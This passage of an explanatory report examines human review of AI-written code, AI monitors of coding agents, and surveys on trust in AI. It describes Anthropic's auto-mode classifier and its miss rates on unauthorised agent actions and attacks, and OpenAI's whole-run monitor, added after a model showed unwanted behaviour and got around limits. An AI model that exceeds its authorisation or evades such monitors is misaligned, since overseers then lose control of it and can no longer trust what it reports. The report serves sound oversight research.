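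Developers at the company propose each change separately, and colleagues can review it before someone merges it into the shared code. The table shows what happened as AI use grew.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share of changes merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
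| Share that an AI system reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

AI probably doesn't explain the whole increase in output. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for trends that affected everyone. They estimate that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but they can't be sure of the size because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them. The firm also gave developers unlimited use, so other companies may see smaller gains.

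The strain on reviewers is easier to see. The number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. For every 100 changes the company handled in early 2025, people reviewed 89 and left 11 unreviewed. By the end there were 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and left 99. People were reviewing more than twice as many changes as before, but the number they left unreviewed still grew about ninefold.

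The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Each reviewer seems to have had a fairly fixed capacity for detailed review, and the extra changes got a quick approval or none. Some approvals without comment may have followed a careful reading that found nothing wrong, but the records don't show which.

Reviewers also did not accept AI-written changes more readily than others. Changes labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments, and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review, than other changes of similar size by the same developer in the same month.

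### Why a flat revert rate proves little

Reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed flat or fell slightly as a share of all changes. That share might have risen if reviewers were letting more faults through. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers were more likely to open bug fixes, as opposed to new features, soon after an AI-written change.

This is reassuring about obvious failures, but a revert records only a fault that someone noticed. In the following invented example, 6% of changes contain a fault, both before and after output doubles.

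| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changes merged in a month | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Changes written with a fault | 60 | 120 |
| Faults that reviewers catch and fix | 30 | 20 |
| Faults that get through | 30 | 100 |
| Faults someone notices later and reverts | 20 | 40 |
| Revert rate | 2% | 2% |
| Faults nobody has found | 10 | 60 |

The revert rate stays at 2% while the number of hidden faults rises sixfold, because people notice a smaller share of the faults that get through. This is plausible when fewer people have read the code. The harbour guards had the same problem when the software's detection rate halved, because the number of alerts they saw hardly changed.

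He and colleagues claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality, and they warn that reverts miss security incidents, lasting defects and code that will be hard to maintain. The company could learn more by planting known faults in a sample of changes, with a safeguard to stop them reaching customers, and counting how many the human and AI reviewers catch.

Public software projects show a similar loss of detail in review. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, studied projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 36% of their original level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46% for the rest. Part of the drop may come from longer changes, because a reviewer who writes the same number of comments on every change writes fewer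 per line as changes grow.

People still reviewed about 80% of the changes without signs of AI use, the same share as before. For the 42 accounts that used automation to submit changes in bulk, each with at least 300 merged in one quarter, the share reviewed by people fell from about half to under 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026), another study of public projects, found that most changes made by a person and an AI together were closed without any explicit review.

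### AI systems that watch the agents

Anthropic responded to careless approval by no longer asking people to approve each step. In August 2026 it made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and in October it announced the same change for most other Claude apps.

In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules let routine actions through, such as reading a file or editing one inside the project. A second AI model checks the rest. A quick first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage rechecks what the first one blocked. If the second stage also blocks the action, the agent has to find another way or ask the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval.

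The checking model sees the user's instructions and the agent's actions, but not the agent's account of its work. Anthropic removes that account so that it can't lead the checker to a bad decision. This partly solves the problem of agents writing their own reports, and gives the checker an advantage over a developer who reads only the agent's summary.

On 10,000 ordinary actions, the second stage cut the share wrongly blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. It could also be higher, because the sample included only actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and so left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

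In the later test with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, most of which the testers had approved. The testers had refused only six of the 116 it let through, so using both checks would have caught 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. If their errors had been unrelated to auto mode's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, though, and may have used the two modes for different work. The comparison also leaves out sessions that weren't flagged. Apollo Research, an outside firm, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Anthropic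 still recommends that people review actions themselves for high-stakes changes to systems in use.

OpenAI describes a similar change in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited internal use of a model built to work alone for long periods, the company saw unwanted behaviour that its earlier tests had not caught, and paused access. It concluded that checking single actions was no longer enough, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result nobody would have approved.

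OpenAI therefore added an AI monitor that follows the whole run. If it detects signs that the model is getting around a limit, it can pause the work and alert the user, who reviews what happened and decides whether to continue. OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier problem cases and says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. It gives no detection rate.

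After restoring access, OpenAI adjusted the system to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It says this did not weaken the safeguards, and it reports no serious circumvention in the weeks since. Both claims depend on how well the company can detect what the system misses, much as SNCF's search of its incident reports could find only incidents that somebody had noticed.

### What the person's trust then rests on

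A developer who approves every step can at least base their trust on what they have seen the agent do. A developer who uses an AI monitor instead relies on its detection rate, its rules for what counts as dangerous, and the company that tested it. They can judge what the monitor blocks but learn little about what it misses.

Auto mode checks for actions that are destructive or that the user hasn't authorised. It may correctly allow an agent to save a file containing a bad calculation, because saving the file does no harm. A developer therefore can't take the lack of interruptions as a sign that the work is correct. The AI reviewers at He and colleagues' company do check the code itself, but the company's revert rate doesn't measure how many faults they catch.

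An agent and a monitor from the same company may fail on the same cases. A monitor from another developer might not share the agent's failures, but someone would have to test that.

People will depend more on monitors as the number of agents grows. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, although the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic estimated in August that Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development, meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises and corrects it and approves the result.

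Bodkin and colleagues also cite a scale of AI adoption by Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code. At its fourth step, hundreds or thousands of agents run at once, Claude starts most of them, and people look only at exceptions. Cherny places Anthropic at the third step and moving towards the fourth. If one person oversaw 1,000 agents and each raised one alert in an eight-hour day, they would have about 29 seconds per alert. The officer on duty during the Cannes film festival couldn't keep up with alerts arriving at about that rate.

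People may also lose the knowledge they need to judge an alert. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". They also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. The developers who used AI ended up worse at reading and debugging code, and on average they weren't much faster.

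Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors pick pieces of work at an AI company and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI help. If nobody can, the company would have to pause any release that depends on that work until someone understands it. Auditors would need to check only a sample. If the people responsible couldn't explain a quarter of all pieces of work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one such piece.

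Nobody has yet tried such audits at a leading AI company. They would show whether anyone still understands the work well enough to oversee it, but a developer can explain a change correctly and still have missed a fault in it. Bodkin and colleagues describe a separate proposal by Chan and colleagues that comes closer to a seeded test. A company would direct an AI system to sabotage the company's research and see whether its everyday oversight catches the attempt.

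## Surveys: what people say about trusting and checking AI

Usage records show which of an agent's requests developers approve, but finding out whether developers trust the agent requires asking them. Stanton and Jensen's first claim is about users' perceptions, so surveys can test it directly. If people need to trust AI before they will use it, few should say they use AI they don't trust.

### Trust questionnaires

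In 2000, Jian, Bisantz and Drury published a widely used questionnaire on trust in automation. People rate 12 statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "I am wary of the system", and most of the others express trust, such as "The system is reliable". Researchers often reverse the scores for the distrust statements and average all 12.

Robert Hoffman and colleagues wrote a newer questionnaire for AI systems that explain their output. Users rate, for example, whether the tool does the task better than a novice and whether they feel safe relying on it for right answers. The skin-lesion trial in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* used another questionnaire, the Trust in AI Scale, which covers ability, integrity and transparency, among other things.

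These scores alone can't show whether trust is calibrated. Suppose the harbour guard's average on the 2000 questionnaire is 5.2, and seeded tests show that the camera software detects 90% of intruders. Nobody can say whether 5.2 is too high, because no rule converts a score out of seven into a detection rate.

The average can also hide important differences. A guard who gives 6 for "reliable" and 6 for "wary" averages 4 on those two statements, because the 6 for "wary" is reversed to 2. A guard who gives 4 for both also averages 4. The first guard thinks the software usually works but watches for exceptions, while the second may have no opinion.

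A better question for calibration would be, "Of 100 people who climb the fence at night, how many will the software detect?" A manager could compare an answer of 95 with the result of a seeded test. But the guard would mostly be guessing, because they have never seen the climbers the software missed.

Self-reports are still common in research. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* reviews 22 experiments that all measured behaviour, and 20 of them also collected participants' own ratings.

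### Willingness to trust AI in 47 countries

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports an online survey by the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. Between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, 48,340 people in 47 countries completed the survey. The researchers chose samples to represent each country's population, though people over 65 were slightly under-represented in eight countries.

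| | All countries | Advanced economies | Emerging economies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to trust AI systems | 46% | 39% | 57% |
| Use AI regularly | 66% | 58% | 80% |
| Smallest possible share who use AI regularly but aren't willing to trust it | 20% | 19% | 23% |

The last row is the difference between the other two. At least a fifth of all respondents used AI without being willing to trust it, since that many would remain even if everyone willing to trust it also used it.

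This result may not refute the claim that people must trust AI to use it, because the questions about trust and use may concern different systems. Gillespie and colleagues randomly assigned each person to answer the attitude questions about one of four subjects: generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI in general. The figure for use covers any AI tool. Someone who was asked about AI in hiring and distrusts it, but uses and trusts a chatbot, would therefore count as using AI without trusting it.

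The remaining 54% also include people who were unsure. The University of Melbourne's press release *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* therefore overstates the result when it describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI".

People in emerging economies were more likely to trust AI and to use it. Trust may encourage use, but these people were also more likely to have had training in AI (50% versus 32%), which could increase both.

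Two in three employees reported relying on AI output without evaluating it. The figure may include both people who skipped one check and people who never check. Skipping a check can be sensible when an error would do little harm. However, over half of employees said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI, so some of the skipped checks would probably have been worthwhile.

KPMG helped fund the survey, although the university team says it did the research independently. The report recommends that organisations invest in AI training and governance, and KPMG sells advice on both. That is a reason to be careful with the recommendations, but it doesn't make the percentages wrong.

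### Software developers

In 2024 and 2025, Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked developers how much they trusted the accuracy of AI output in their own work.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools | 62% | 79% | 83% (new wording) |
| Trust the accuracy of the output | 43% | 33% | Different question |
| Distrust the accuracy of the output | 31% | 46% | Different question |
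| Have a favourable view of using AI tools | 72% | 60% | 62% |

The earlier figures for use and attitudes come from Stack Overflow's *Getting ready for 2026 results* (2026). The 2024 figures for trust and distrust come from The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* and ITPro's *84% of software developers are now using AI*. The 83% is the share left after subtracting the 17.2% of developers who used no AI tools in 2026, a figure from TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout*.

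Stack Overflow suggests that adding a neutral answer option affected the 2025 results on trust. The new option might have lowered the share of people who said they trusted AI, but it couldn't explain the 15-percentage-point rise in the share who distrusted it.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) is a better test of whether people use AI they distrust, because its questions about use and trust both concern developers' own work. In the survey, 78.5% of respondents used AI tools and 45.7% distrusted their accuracy. Even if every non-user distrusted the tools, about 24% of respondents would still have used tools whose accuracy they distrusted. Almost the same number of people answered each question, so missing answers are unlikely to change this figure much.

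Developers can therefore use a tool without trusting its accuracy. But they could still trust it in Lee and See's sense, which is about whether the tool will help them achieve their goal, while expecting many errors. A tool may still save time if a third of its suggestions are wrong but the errors are easy to spot. In 2025, about 52% of developers said AI had improved their productivity, while 66% complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite". Developers who held both opinions may have been well calibrated.

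Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) gives the answers of 14,304 people. It replaced the question about accuracy with one that let people attach conditions to their trust.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
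| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that mention trust and reports that 87% of developers have some trust in AI's output, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Trust was 33% in the 2025 survey, and the comparison is misleading because a developer who distrusted AI's accuracy in 2025 could truthfully say in 2026 that they trust output they can easily verify, without having changed their mind.

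The most popular answer is arguably about checking rather than trust, since a quick check removes most of the uncertainty. Without that answer, the total falls from 87% to 39%. Only 6.6% trusted AI with important decisions, where they had the most to lose. A harbour guard could give the most popular answer about alerts, but not about a screen that shows no alerts.

The surveys also don't represent all developers. The respondents are volunteers, and Stack Overflow recruits them mostly through its own channels, such as its blog and emails, according to Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026). This could make developers look more sceptical than they are, because those who are happy with AI's answers have less reason to visit the site. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 64% said they were visiting less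 for simple questions.

Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells what it calls "verified, technical knowledge" to improve AI's performance and people's trust in AI. Its finding that 93% of developers think it is at least somewhat important for AI to cite its sources is good publicity for that product.

### The American public

The Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Only 9% were more excited than concerned, the lowest share since Pew began asking in 2021. A month earlier, Gallup found that 52% of American workers used AI at work at least a few times a year. Daily use had risen from 4% in 2023 to 15%. Both sets of results appear in Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, a blog post by a manager of software teams.

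The post's author guesses that many of the worried people also use AI. That may be right, but Pew and Gallup surveyed different people. Even if both figures applied to the same group of workers, the share who both worry and use AI could be anywhere from 4% to 52%.

Concern is also different from distrust. A translator may worry about AI precisely because she trusts it to translate well enough to replace her.

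### Why people use AI they say they distrust

Some people may think of AI in general when asked about trust, and of a particular tool when asked about use. This could explain much of the gap between trust and use in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, where people were more sceptical about AI's safety, security and effects on society than about its technical ability. It explains less of the gap among developers, because Stack Overflow asked them about the tools in their own workflow.

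Employers may also require people to use AI, as the warehouse worker's employer did. Half of the employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey felt they would be left behind if they didn't use it. Marc Backes, a software engineer quoted in Entrepreneur's *Here's What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026), said he feared falling behind the rest of the industry, even though his manager wasn't pushing him to use AI.

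Other results suggest that many employees use AI by choice. Most used free public tools rather than ones their employer provided, and almost half admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, about 28% of respondents agreed that their company's rules didn't allow them to use AI agents. Being required to use AI probably explains some of its use by people who distrust it, but these surveys don't show how much.

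There is better evidence that people trust AI for some tasks and not others. In 2025, 76% of the developers who answered a question about tasks they would keep from AI did not plan to use it for deployment and monitoring (releasing software to customers and keeping it running). In 2026, 67% of developers who used AI in their work used it to write code in areas they knew well, but only 20% used it to release, run or repair working systems. A developer could use AI every day and still not trust it with the work where an error would do the most damage.

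But this caution has limits. Sonar, which sells code-checking software, surveyed more than 1,100 developers who had used AI at work. The Japanese technology site @IT reported in *AIコーディングが日常化、だが「コードを信頼できない」「検証もやり切れない」* (2026) that 58% of them used AI on services their organisations considered critical. These developers may have given it only the safer parts of that work.

People who trust AI for some tasks but not others can use it while distrusting it, but this doesn't explain why distrust grew between 2024 and 2025. A plausible reason is experience, since someone who starts using a tool every day will see more of its mistakes, and may trust it less while finding more jobs it can do. The annual surveys can't confirm this because they don't follow the same people from year to year.

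Distrustful people might also use AI safely by checking its work. In Sonar's survey, just 4% of developers fully trusted AI's code to work correctly. Although 95% spent time reviewing or correcting the code, only 48% fully agreed that they always checked it before committing it (saving it to the project's record of changes). So at least 48% didn't fully trust the code and didn't fully agree that they always checked it.

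That figure may overstate how careless developers are. Someone who trusts the code a great deal and checks it nine times out of ten would be in this group. Sonar also benefits if companies believe developers don't check enough.

On the other hand, people may overstate how carefully they check. In Anthropic's staged test, 86% of paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command, though most of them would probably not have said they do that. To find out whether distrust makes developers check more, researchers would have to ask each developer how often they think a particular tool is wrong, then plant errors in its output and count how many the developer catches.
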